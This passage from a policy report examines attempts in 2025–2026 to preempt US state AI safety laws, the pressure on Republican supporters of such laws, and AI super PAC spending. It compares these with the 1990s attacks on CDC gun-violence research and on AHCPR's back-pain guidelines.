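Other bills have included preemption. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would override certain state laws and impose a duty on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. The bill Anthropic drafted in the fall of 2026 would have overridden state laws on frontier AI.

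### The law in December 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of these proposals, and the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois still stood.

| Attempt | Method | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Removed by the Senate |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Lawsuits and conditions on federal money | In force, but cannot cancel a state law |
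| White House framework, March 2026 | Recommendations to Congress | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three-year ceiling on laws about AI development | A discussion draft, partly succeeded by the FRONTIER Act |
| FTC statement, July 2026 | Claim that existing federal law overrides some state laws | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Ceiling in three areas with no end date, changed to a floor in the November outline | Not passed |

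House leaders had been slow to bring AI bills to a vote. Committees approved 11 of them over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills expire if Congress hasn't passed them by the end of its term in early January, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would then have to reintroduce it.

### Why Colorado rewrote its AI Act

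Colorado is the main example of a state that retreated without a federal statute forcing it to. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination when using AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. In his order, Trump singled out the act, saying it might force models to produce false results. The order didn't mention California's AI laws, as the law firm Latham & Watkins noted. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act.

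On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled on those suits, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notices. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

Colorado's act faced local opposition before the federal pressure began. Polis had signed the original act with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. In August 2025, after businesses complained that it would be hard to follow, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. This was almost four months before Trump's order, so Colorado would probably have weakened the act without the order.

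The order and the lawsuits may still have affected how far the legislators went. They might have given up the testing requirements because they expected to lose in court, or because a lawsuit gave local businesses a stronger argument. The timing doesn't help decide between these explanations, since the June start date meant legislators had to act that spring anyway. Comparing the final version with drafts from before December 2025 would be more useful. If legislators were planning to keep the testing requirements before the Justice Department got involved, federal pressure would be a much better explanation.

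This report doesn't count Colorado's rewrite of its AI law as a cost of the backlash, because it excludes the weakening of existing rules. If legislators elsewhere gave up plans for similar laws after watching Colorado, that would count. Weakening the law also seems to have offered little protection from Congress, since Bullock thought the June draft would almost certainly have overridden the replacement too.

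### Bills in other states

The best evidence that federal pressure stopped a state AI bill from becoming law comes from Utah. HB 286 would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader that it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

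HB 286 might have failed without the White House letter, since most state AI bills fail. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, fewer than one in eight. But the unanimous committee vote suggests that HB 286 had a better chance than most, and the letter is direct evidence of federal pressure.

Other states still passed AI laws. New York enacted the RAISE Act after Trump's order. Illinois passed a law that requires outside audits, a requirement California's legislators had dropped from SB 53. In Connecticut, CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill, saying it risked creating a "fragmented regulatory environment", but Lamont signed it. All three governors are Democrats, who have less reason than Republicans to do what a Republican White House wants, so any chilling effect is more likely to appear in Republican states.

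A national count of enacted laws might reveal some of it. S&P Global, citing the tracking firm MultiState, reports that states enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before. CCIA's count is lower, presumably because it defines an AI law differently. But a fall in 2026 would be hard to interpret, because some legislatures, including Texas's, hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. The count would also miss bills that sponsors weakened before introducing them or never introduced.

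### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption argue that a company shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of rules for a product it sells everywhere. Trump's order says this is especially hard on startups, which can't afford as many lawyers. Large states can also end up setting policy for people who don't vote there. S&P Global quotes a letter complaining that the RAISE Act made New York a "de facto national regulator".

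CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the cost of a few laws that apply only to the largest developers.

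Those developers face only small differences between state laws. Bullock describes the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical, and the June draft copied some of its provisions almost word for word from SB 53. Companies do have to track differences such as incident-reporting deadlines, but a developer with billions of dollars in revenue can easily afford that.

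Bullock makes a better case for federal rules, based on what states can't do well. Illinois lets AI companies choose and pay their auditors, and the law requires little more of those auditors than that they be competent and follow generally accepted standards. He expects this to produce lenient audits. Under the June draft, CAISI could have set minimum standards for audits, banned conflicts of interest and revoked bad auditors' licenses. He also notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety framework, and a federal agency with the power to write regulations could demand a better one.

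This is an argument for federal regulation, but it doesn't require Congress to block state laws on subjects that federal law doesn't cover. Bullock would accept what he calls "one-to-one preemption", in which Congress replaces state rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting with strong federal rules on the same subjects. He opposed the June draft because he thought it covered much more. He also worried that it would lock in a framework that was good enough for 2026 but would become inadequate, since states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws.

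Trahan's floor would avoid that problem, but it would provide little of the uniformity that businesses want. A company selling nationwide would still have to meet the strictest state's requirements.

### How long a temporary ceiling lasts

The three-year limit in the June draft made it look much milder than the ten-year moratorium, but Congress can renew a temporary ban. Suppose that every time the ceiling is about to expire, Congress renews it for another three years with probability r. The first three years are certain. The ceiling reaches a second term with probability r, a third with probability r², and so on, so its expected length in years is

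3 + 3r + 3r² + … = 3/(1 − r).

| Probability of each renewal (r) | Expected length | Chance of lasting more than ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 years | 0% |
| 0.5 | 6 years | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 15 years | 51% |

These values of r are illustrative, because nobody knows how likely Congress would be to renew a ceiling on AI laws. At any value above 0.7, the three-year ceiling would last longer on average than a ten-year moratorium that Congress never renewed. However, the actual duration could vary widely, and even at r = 0.8 the ceiling would have a one-in-five chance of ending after its first three years.

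The formula also assumes that r stays the same, but it might fall after a serious AI accident, or rise as companies got used to the ceiling and state officials who understood AI moved to other jobs. Congress repeatedly renewed an earlier "temporary" ban, on state internet taxes, and then made it permanent.

An expiration date helps the states even if renewal is likely. Opponents can let a temporary ceiling expire by blocking the renewal bill in one chamber of Congress. Removing a permanent ceiling, like the one in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, would require majorities in both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

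A three-year ceiling could delay protection for more than three years even if it expired on time, because companies usually get time to prepare for a new law. The RAISE Act, for example, takes effect more than a year after New York's governor first signed it. If a state passed a similar law on the day the ceiling ended, its residents might wait another year for its protection.

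## Republican supporters of AI safety rules

A federal AI safety law would need Republican votes for at least the next two years. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Republicans also control many state legislatures, including Utah's. Advocates therefore need Republicans who will vote for safety rules, and people other Republicans trust to explain the case for them.

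### How much a messenger's party matters

In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked American students to judge either a generous welfare plan or a strict one. When the plans had no party labels, liberal students preferred the generous plan and conservative students the strict one. When Cohen told them which party supported the plan, they mostly followed their party, even when the plan went against their usual views.

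Trump's opinion can have a similar effect. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told randomly chosen survey respondents that Trump supported a particular policy. Republicans who were told this were more likely to support the policy, whether it was liberal or conservative.

An experiment on climate change is closer to the problem facing AI safety advocates. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting Misinformation about Climate Change*, showed people statements about the scientific consensus and varied the speaker's party. Republicans who spoke against their party's usual position were the most persuasive.

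These experiments didn't cover AI, and party isn't the only influence on voters. In 2011, the political scientist John Bullock found that people with some information about a policy responded to the policy at least as much as to party leaders' views. But few voters know what a bill like SB 53 requires, so party probably matters more than usual. Researchers could run an AI version of the experiment by telling some Republicans that Senator Josh Hawley supports a bill, others that Trump opposes it, and a third group both. The third group would be the most realistic, and its response might disappoint advocates.

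### Utah's AI bill

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work in sales at Google, sponsored HB 286, the Utah bill that the White House called "unfixable". It used the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53, but also required child-protection plans for large chatbots that minors were likely to use. According to a Better Utah Institute summary, the bill would have fined repeat offenders up to $3 million per violation, three times California's maximum.

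Fiefia argued for the bill by talking about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family says ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. This was a sensible approach for a Republican, since Trump's executive order calling for federal preemption had exempted child-safety laws.

A committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) recommended HB 286 on 27 January by 8 votes to 0. On 5 February the House postponed floor action on the bill, according to the voting history compiled by PRIA. The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is dated a week later. It is one sentence long and contains no legal argument or suggested amendments.

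The bill never left the Utah House, which filed it with the session's other failed bills on 6 March, but Broadband Breakfast says it died in the state Senate. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) wrongly puts the memo before the postponement.

The memo therefore can't explain the first delay, but private pressure might. Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (15 February 2026) cites a source who said White House officials had urged Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks not to move the bill forward. Some of those conversations could have taken place before 5 February. The House speaker, Mike Schultz, later said he understood the administration's concerns. White House pressure is still the most likely reason the bill never got a final vote, but the case would be stronger if the memo had come before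 the first delay.

The bill's Republican supporters kept speaking out despite pressure from the White House. Fiefia politely described the memo as the start of "a future partnership and dialogue" (KUER, *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026). In June he signed the state lawmakers' letter against a federal freeze on state AI laws. Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, said regulation should be left to the states and that he would get involved if companies were "selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". In September, while Trump was calling fears about AI a hoax, Cox asked Congress for mandatory safety reports and whistleblower protection (Gehrke, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*, 2026).

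Fiefia's career didn't suffer either. On 23 June he beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. That wasn't necessarily a vote for AI regulation. Taylor Morgan, a political consultant quoted in Utah News Dispatch's *Unpacking Utah's primary upsets* (2026), thought Fiefia had simply "outworked" McCay. Senate President Stuart Adams lost his race that night after chairing the authority that had given initial approval to an enormous data center. AI did affect that race, but through a dispute about land, water and electricity.

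### The attack on Humans First

Humans First tried to build a mass movement for AI safety with conservative and progressive wings. Two employees of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, incorporated the group in January 2026, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran and longtime Trump supporter, led the conservative wing. Alexander McCoy, who had helped organize events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led the progressive wing. Joe Allen, who had covered AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, co-founded the group.

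In March, while Humans First was meeting in a Manhattan church, David Sacks shared an essay about the group on X and called it "a censorship power play". The post got more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. In the essay, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel argued that effective altruists had created Humans First to trick conservatives into supporting AI regulation. His publication, The Dossier, repeated the argument in *Astroturf and EA Dollars* after the group changed its structure.

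Part of the accusation was true. CAIS had set up the group and lent it money, and by the summer Kremer still hadn't repaid the loan and wouldn't disclose its size. CAIS itself had received more than $10.5 million from the EA-linked grantmaker Open Philanthropy by early 2024. But the funding doesn't show that the conservatives in the group were insincere. Before Humans First existed, Allen was already warning about Silicon Valley's wish to transcend human nature, and even Schachtel conceded that Bannon's suspicion of AI might be genuine.

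Both main accounts come from sources with a possible conflict of interest. Schachtel advises the industry-affiliated group Innovation Council Action, and Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

A month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First became a purely conservative organization with Kremer as its chair. Allen left because he disliked the split, and McCoy left while the progressive wing was becoming a separate group. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that left and right "operate in completely different ways" and that the combination was never going to work. Transformer thinks the EA accusation played a significant role. The timing supports this view, but a coalition of Trump and Harris supporters might well have broken up even without Sacks's attack. If the attack did cause the split, advocates lost one of the few organizations where left and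 right worked together.

The new structure didn't satisfy the critics. Berrien's *Fake MAGA?*, in the Daily Wire, accused the group of using a leftist network to organize protests. In July, *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) made a similar charge. Critics also targeted Kremer's past. She had helped get the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and Nathan Leamer, who works for the advocacy arm of the industry super PAC Leading the Future, said that nobody was better at "storming buildings". Her role in the rally makes her loyalty to Trump hard to question but repels many other people.

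Even so, prominent Trump supporters kept working with the group. In May more than 60 of them, including Bannon, signed its letter asking Trump to have the most powerful AI models examined and approved before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). This request goes well beyond SB 53, which lets companies release a model without approval. At a data center protest in New Jersey that summer, most of the people Transformer interviewed knew little about Humans First except its name, so they probably hadn't heard the argument about its donors.

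*Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) describes the "America First AI Policy" platform that the group published in October. Visa restrictions aren't a standard AI safety proposal, so appealing to conservatives may have changed what the group asks for as well as who leads it.

### Republicans in Congress

Hawley has supported strict AI rules since before the backlash peaked. In 2023 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed licensing advanced AI models, and in 2025 they proposed requiring government evaluations of them. In September 2026 he chaired the hearing at which METR testified. Other Republicans have defended narrower parts of AI oversight. Senator Ted Budd, for example, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research.

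Hawley's public support for AI safety rules is weak evidence that other Republicans can safely speak up. He won reelection in 2024 and won't face voters again until 2030, so a super PAC can do little to him for now. House members have to run every two years, and first-time candidates have no record to run on.

### Election spending in 2026

AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections by 6 November, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Industry-side groups spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted safety rules or populist limits on the power of AI companies spent $44.4 million. The total depends on which groups one counts. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million, from a different tracker.

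Leading the Future, the main industry network, got most of its money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First, the main safety network. Each network had one arm for supporting Democrats and another for supporting Republicans. Two populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, concentrated on defeating candidates.

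| Network | Candidates in Gage's account of the general election | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Supported three Republicans in competitive races | All three lost |
| Public First, Democratic arm | Supported four Democrats | All four won |
| Public First, Republican arm | Supported five Republicans | Four lost; Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Opposed nine Republicans and one Democrat | All ten lost |

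Gage credits the populist groups with 11 victories out of 11, but that total includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so they defeated ten people.

These results are weak evidence about backlash against AI safety, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and Republicans tended to lose whichever side of the AI debate supported them. In Florida's 25th district, Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat supported by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, the Republican supported by Public First. Based on the AI money alone, Moskowitz's win would suggest that Florida voters had rejected AI safety, but the defeat of the industry's Senate candidate in South Carolina would suggest the opposite about voters there.

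Much of the advertising also had nothing to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. The industry network praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Voters who chose a candidate because of these ads were not expressing an opinion about AI.

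A fairer test would compare Republicans whom Public First supported with similar Republicans it didn't, in districts that voted the same way in 2024. Even that comparison would be very uncertain, because Gage's account includes only five Republicans.

### Spending against the sponsors of safety laws

Leading the Future's most expensive campaign was against Alex Bores, a Democrat who co-authored New York's RAISE Act and ran in the June primary for New York's 12th congressional district. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

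The industry gained little from Bores's loss to Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It's also unclear whether the attack caused Bores's loss, since the AI groups supporting him spent nearly twice as much as those opposing him. Scott Wiener, the Democrat who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress in November with Public First's support.

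There is less evidence that Leading the Future punished Republicans for supporting safety laws. In the fall it spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. By then the network was having trouble with its donors. It reported no new donations for the third quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected.

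The network may have had more influence before the campaign began. It launched in August 2025 with around $100 million to spend, and a Republican legislator considering an AI bill that winter couldn't have known how poorly its spending would work.

Safety advocates also had to spend money looking for Republican support. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Public First's nonprofit announced a $15 million project in July to win over conservatives. Only part of this spending is due to backlash, since advocates would have needed to persuade Republicans even if Trump had taken no position. But his attacks on Anthropic probably made that harder. A Republican candidate who accepts help from a group that Anthropic finances can expect opponents to mention it.

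Secret funding could make this worse. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes Public First for raising money through a nonprofit that can hide its donors, while Leading the Future's super PAC discloses all of its donors. Critics had accused Humans First of hiding its funding sources, and undisclosed donors make that accusation easier to repeat.

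### Opinion among Republican voters

Ordinary Republicans are about as worried about AI as Democrats. In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll that Transformer cites, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Republicans were more worried in Pew's 2021 poll, by 45% to 31%. The gap closed because concern grew much more among Democrats than among Republicans.

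Republicans also support regulation almost as much as Democrats do. In a more recent poll by the AI Policy Institute, 77% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats wanted guardrails on AI. The institute itself favors regulation, and "guardrails" is vague enough that people who want them can still disagree about any particular law. Pew's question has a similar limitation, because someone who is concerned about AI in daily life may be thinking about jobs or fake videos rather than an AI system escaping human control.

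On this evidence, AI risk had not become a partisan issue among voters by the summer of 2026, even though it divided Republican politicians. But both polls came before Trump's remarks in September, and Barber and Pope's experiment suggests that some Republicans would change their minds to agree with him. Pollsters could check this by asking the same question again and reporting the answers by party. If Republican concern fell while Democratic concern kept rising, Trump's statements would be a likely cause. If both rose, the incidents at AI companies would seem to matter more to voters than the president's opinion.

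### Which Republican messengers are replaceable

Candidates who lose an election are the easiest to replace, since Public First can support different Republicans in 2028. A defeated legislator loses a vote and the power to introduce bills but can still speak publicly. Bores spoke at a conference on AI risk in Washington three months after losing the primary, on the same day as Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders, according to *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026).

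Republicans who stop speaking up for AI safety are hard to detect. No prominent Republican has publicly abandoned AI safety and blamed pressure from the industry or the White House. The closest example is the Utah House, whose leaders let a bill expire after a Republican-led committee had supported it without dissent. A better measure would be to compare the number of Republicans who sponsor AI safety bills in the 2027 state sessions with the number in 2025. This loss may be easy to reverse, because legislators who have gone quiet can speak up again once the pressure ends.

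A messenger who loses the trust of other Republicans would be the hardest to replace. Kremer has been organizing conservatives since 2009, and money could not quickly give someone else the same history. *As US pushes to 'win' AI race* reports that Mitt Romney, the former senator from Utah, joined the debate over AI in November. He is unlikely to persuade Trump's supporters, however, because he voted to convict Trump at both impeachment trials. So far the attacks on Kremer have come mostly from people who already opposed AI regulation, and the signatures on her May letter suggest that she still had influential allies after the first attacks.

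Fiefia is still in office, hasn't changed his views, and will move to the Utah Senate in 2027. He may still have trouble passing a bill there. Adams, the defeated Senate president, had been grooming Kirk Cullimore as his successor. Cullimore is the majority leader, and the White House sent its memo to him.

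## Gun-violence research and medical guidelines after the attacks of the 1990s

Nobody can tell yet whether Republicans who have gone quiet about AI will speak up again, but two American disputes from the 1990s are old enough to show how long such caution can last. The gun lobby attacked research by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, and back surgeons attacked a small agency that advised doctors on which treatments work.

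### What the Dickey Amendment forbade

In 1993, CDC-funded researchers found that people in homes with a gun were more likely to be murdered there. Opponents of such research then tried to shut down the CDC's injury center. They failed, but funding for the research almost disappeared, according to The Incidental Economist's *Why a lot of important research is not being done*.

The measure that did pass, in 1996, was a rider (a provision attached to a spending bill). Jay Dickey, a Republican representative from Arkansas, inserted it with the support of the National Rifle Association (NRA). It barred the CDC from using injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control".

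This wording doesn't ban research. A grant to count how many shootings involve stolen guns would have been legal. But Congress also cut the CDC's budget by exactly the amount the agency had been spending on firearm injuries, according to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*. The sum was only $2.6 million, and Congress returned it, but for work on brain injuries.

Officials interpreted the rider in light of the cut. Nobody had defined "promote", and a hostile member of Congress could apply the word to any finding that guns are dangerous. An official who misjudged what was allowed might lose the injury center far more than $2.6 million, a risk officials could avoid by funding nothing on guns. Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues report in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* that the rider left both CDC officials and researchers uncertain about what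 they could study.

### How much research went missing

*Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence* (Stark and Shah, 2017) used death rates to predict how much federal research money and how many publications each of the 30 leading causes of death in the United States would attract. It then looked at how far gun violence fell short of those predictions.

| Gun violence, 2004–2015 | Predicted | Actual | Actual as share of predicted |
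|---|---|---|---|
| Federal research funding | $1.4 billion | $22 million | 1.6% |
| Publications | 38,897 | 1,738 | 4.5% |

Relative to its death rate, gun violence had the fewest publications of the 30 causes of death, and only falls received less funding. No lobby has campaigned against research on falls. Stark and Shah acknowledge that injuries in general attract little research money, but gun violence also received less than other injuries such as car accidents and poisoning.

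Their prediction isn't an estimate of what the government would have spent without the Dickey Amendment. If the CDC had kept spending $2.6 million a year, it would have spent about $31 million over those 12 years, or roughly 2% of the $1.4 billion shortfall. Even ten times that amount would have covered less than a quarter of it. Most of the shortfall therefore exists because the government was already spending so little on the subject before the NRA won.

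Stark and Shah's most quoted comparison is their weakest. They wrote that gun violence killed about as many people as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but that research on gun violence received 0.7% as much funding. The comparison angered critics, The Trace (2017) reports. It probably undercounts sepsis deaths, because death certificates often name a cancer or an infection as the underlying cause even when the patient finally died of sepsis. Stark told The Trace that he had no political agenda, and he had earned NRA patches for marksmanship as a child.

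Changes over time are better evidence of the amendment's effect. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* found that publications rose, fell for about a decade from the late 1990s or early 2000s, and then rose again. The pattern was similar in the clinical, life and social sciences. But gun homicides fell by about 40% between 1993 and 1999, so researchers may have found the problem less urgent.

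Ladapo and colleagues partly addressed this difficulty by comparing publications about young people and guns with publications about other leading causes of death. According to Stark and Shah's summary, the number of publications on guns grew less than expected. A general slump in medical research can't explain that, but declining interest in guns still could.

The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, kept funding research on gun crime after 1996, according to *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*. This counts against the explanation that falling crime had made the subject seem less important, because a crime agency would have had at least as much reason as the CDC to drop it. But criminal justice research mostly concerns deterrence and investigation, while public health researchers are more likely to study how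 to prevent shootings by changing people's surroundings or giving them support. Federally funded research on guns therefore continued, but on a narrower range of questions.

The attacks also damaged careers. Mark Rosenberg, who ran the CDC's injury center, left in 1999 and says the agency fired him. Garen Wintemute, an emergency physician at the University of California, Davis, put more than $1 million of his own money into his research. Few young scientists could do that, and anyone who chose another subject in 1997 would have been well into a career in it by the time grants resumed. Stark had never worked on gun violence before his 2017 study, which he did intermittently with support from an NIH training grant.

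### Why the money took so long to return

By 2011 Congress had extended similar language to NIH. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The next month President Obama explained in a memorandum that the amendment didn't prohibit research, and he directed both agencies to fund some.

NIH soon funded three studies explicitly about firearm injuries, according to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*. The CDC largely avoided the subject, and a 2016 article in the medical journal JAMA was headlined "CDC avoids gun violence research but NIH funds it". Both agencies were by then working under much the same restriction, so its wording can't explain why they responded differently.

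One explanation is that Congress had punished the CDC but not NIH. Another is that NIH is much richer and could pay for a few studies without asking anyone. Obama requested an extra $10 million for the CDC's gun research every year from 2014 to 2017, and Congress refused every time, according to Vice's *The gun lobby is suffocating firearm research*. But the CDC had paid for gun studies from its injury budget before 1996 and could have tried that again after the memorandum. Its reluctance is the best sign in this case that caution outlasted the mistaken belief in a ban.

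By 2012 Dickey had changed his mind. That year he and Rosenberg, his former opponent, wrote in the Washington Post that the government should study how to prevent gun injuries. Few people could have been more credible to Republicans on this, but the money did not come for more than seven years.

Two events helped to increase federal funding for gun-violence research. In March 2018, a month after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Congress clarified that the CDC could do such research. Democrats then won the House, and in December 2019 Congress provided $25 million for 2020, split equally between the CDC and NIH. That was more than the total Stark and Shah had found for 2004 to 2015. The compromise left Dickey's sentence in place, and Congress kept renewing it.

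The CDC and NIH awarded more than $150 million for research on preventing firearm injuries between 2020 and 2022, according to *Information Needs and Data Harmonization*. Three years at $25 million a year would total only half that, so the figure presumably includes other NIH money or later payments on long grants. Congress continued the special funding after 2022. But in April 2025 the Trump administration laid off many of the injury center's staff, and its 2026 budget proposal would have closed the center. The layoffs were part of staff cuts across the health department, so they don't show that the dispute over gun research had resumed.

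Funding also couldn't quickly replace data that nobody had collected. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* quotes a description of the available data as "disordered and highly segmented" and attributes this to the long gap in funding. According to *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, no public body keeps a definitive list of mass shootings, partly because of the amendment. That study had to use four private data sets, each with its own definition of a mass shooting.

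### The back surgeons' campaign

Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) in 1989, after studies found that doctors in different places treated similar patients very differently. The agency paid for research on which treatments worked. It also convened expert panels to write guidelines, which doctors did not have to follow.

One of its research teams reviewed the evidence on low-back pain. The team found no evidence to support spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae together, and found that complications were common. A guideline on back problems followed in December 1994. *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (Gray, Gusmano and Collins, 2003) describes what happened next, and The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record* reprints that paper's account of the surgeons' campaign.

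A committee of the North American Spine Society attacked the review's methods and said the agency had wasted taxpayers' money. It also worried that insurers would use the conclusions to limit spinal fusions. Neil Kahanovitz, a back surgeon in Virginia, formed the Center for Patient Advocacy, which organized a letter-writing campaign. One of his patients worked for Representative Henry Bonilla, a Texas Republican on the subcommittee that set the agency's budget. According to Meier's *New effort reopens a medical minefield*, a device maker also sued to stop the guideline's release and lost.

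Eye surgeons had attacked the agency's research on cataracts in 1993, but they never tried to cut its budget. They stopped complaining when the data helped them discredit a government study in which they were accused of operating too often. The back surgeons had no such reason to stop, and by 1995 they could also appeal to a new Republican majority.

That majority already disliked AHCPR because the agency had supplied data and cost estimates for President Clinton's failed health care plan. The House Budget Committee accused the agency of advocacy and recommended ending its funding. *Are Appropriators Actually Authorizers in Sheep's Clothing?* (Ginieczki, 2010) quotes Bonilla telling the agency's head, Clifton Gaus, that surgeons perceived the back-pain study as biased, and that when a perception became that strong, "it may as well be real, whether it is or not".

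On the House floor, Representative Sam Johnson of Texas proposed eliminating the agency's funding. The amendment failed, but the House cut the budget to $65 million, less than half the previous year's. Gray, Gusmano and Collins call this cut "illusory" because Republican leaders had already agreed to accept the Senate's higher figure. The agency received $125 million for 1996. Managed Care (1999) reported that Congress had halved the budget, perhaps based on the House's figure, but official figures show a 21% cut.

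### Whether Congress was just saving money

Congress was cutting spending across the government in 1995, so AHCPR might have lost money even if surgeons had supported it. Representative John Porter, who managed the House spending bill, described the bill's effects in a speech on 2 August (Congressional Record, 1995).

| Part of the bill | Change from 1995 |
|---|---|
| All discretionary spending in the bill | −9% |
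| Health department's discretionary spending | −3.5% |
| NIH | +5.7% |
| AHCPR | −21% |
| National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | −25% |

AHCPR's cut was six times the health department's average, and NIH got an increase, so general thrift can't explain the size of the cut. The back surgeons' opposition doesn't fully explain it either, because the workplace safety institute did worse than AHCPR without having offended them, and the bill abolished 170 other programs. Even without the surgeons, AHCPR would probably have lost a good deal of money because Republicans were hostile to regulation and to Clinton's health plan.

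The gun case is easier to judge. Congress cut exactly the amount that the CDC spent on firearm research and then returned the money for another subject, so it wasn't only trying to save money.

The surgeons probably had more influence on the end of AHCPR's guidelines than on its budget. But the guidelines also had other problems. *Practice Guidelines* (Jaggar 1995), a statement to Congress from its auditors, reported that the guidelines had received mixed reviews. Users admired the thorough evidence reviews but found the guidelines themselves long and vague. The depression guideline was 327 pages long, while a large health maintenance organization used a 44-page one. Doctors could also choose from more than 24,000 guidelines by other organizations.

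Yet in July 1995 the agency was planning to repair the program with narrower topics, shorter texts and permanent panels. Less than a year later Gaus told the House subcommittee that AHCPR would stop writing guidelines. He said that the committee had questioned the need for them and that he had given its suggestion "the most careful and serious consideration". The change of plan fits his explanation, though he also had good reason to flatter the people who controlled his budget. Saving money wasn't much of a motive, since the program cost about $6 million a year and the agency had just lost $34 million.

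### How the agency recovered

AHCPR removed the surgeons' main grievance by giving up the guidelines, and it also had allies. In June 1996 a House subcommittee cut $19 million from the agency's proposed budget and restored the money the same day. AHCPR's *Media Advisory Regarding FY97 Funding* (1996) credited support from the health care industry for the restoration.

The agency's budget passed its 1995 level in 1999, when it reached $171 million. Prices had risen by about 9% since 1995, so the budget did not recover in real terms until 2000. From 1996 through 1998, the agency received about $63 million less in total than it would have at the 1995 level.

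John Eisenberg, who became the agency's director in 1997, helped. He was a friend of the Republican senator Bill Frist, and he visited members of both parties on the House subcommittee. One of them, Randall Cunningham, had once proposed a drastic cut to the agency's budget. After the meeting, Cunningham offered to arrange a town hall in San Diego where the agency could explain its work to voters. Ginieczki, who handled the agency's relations with Congress, attended these meetings and so may give them too much credit.

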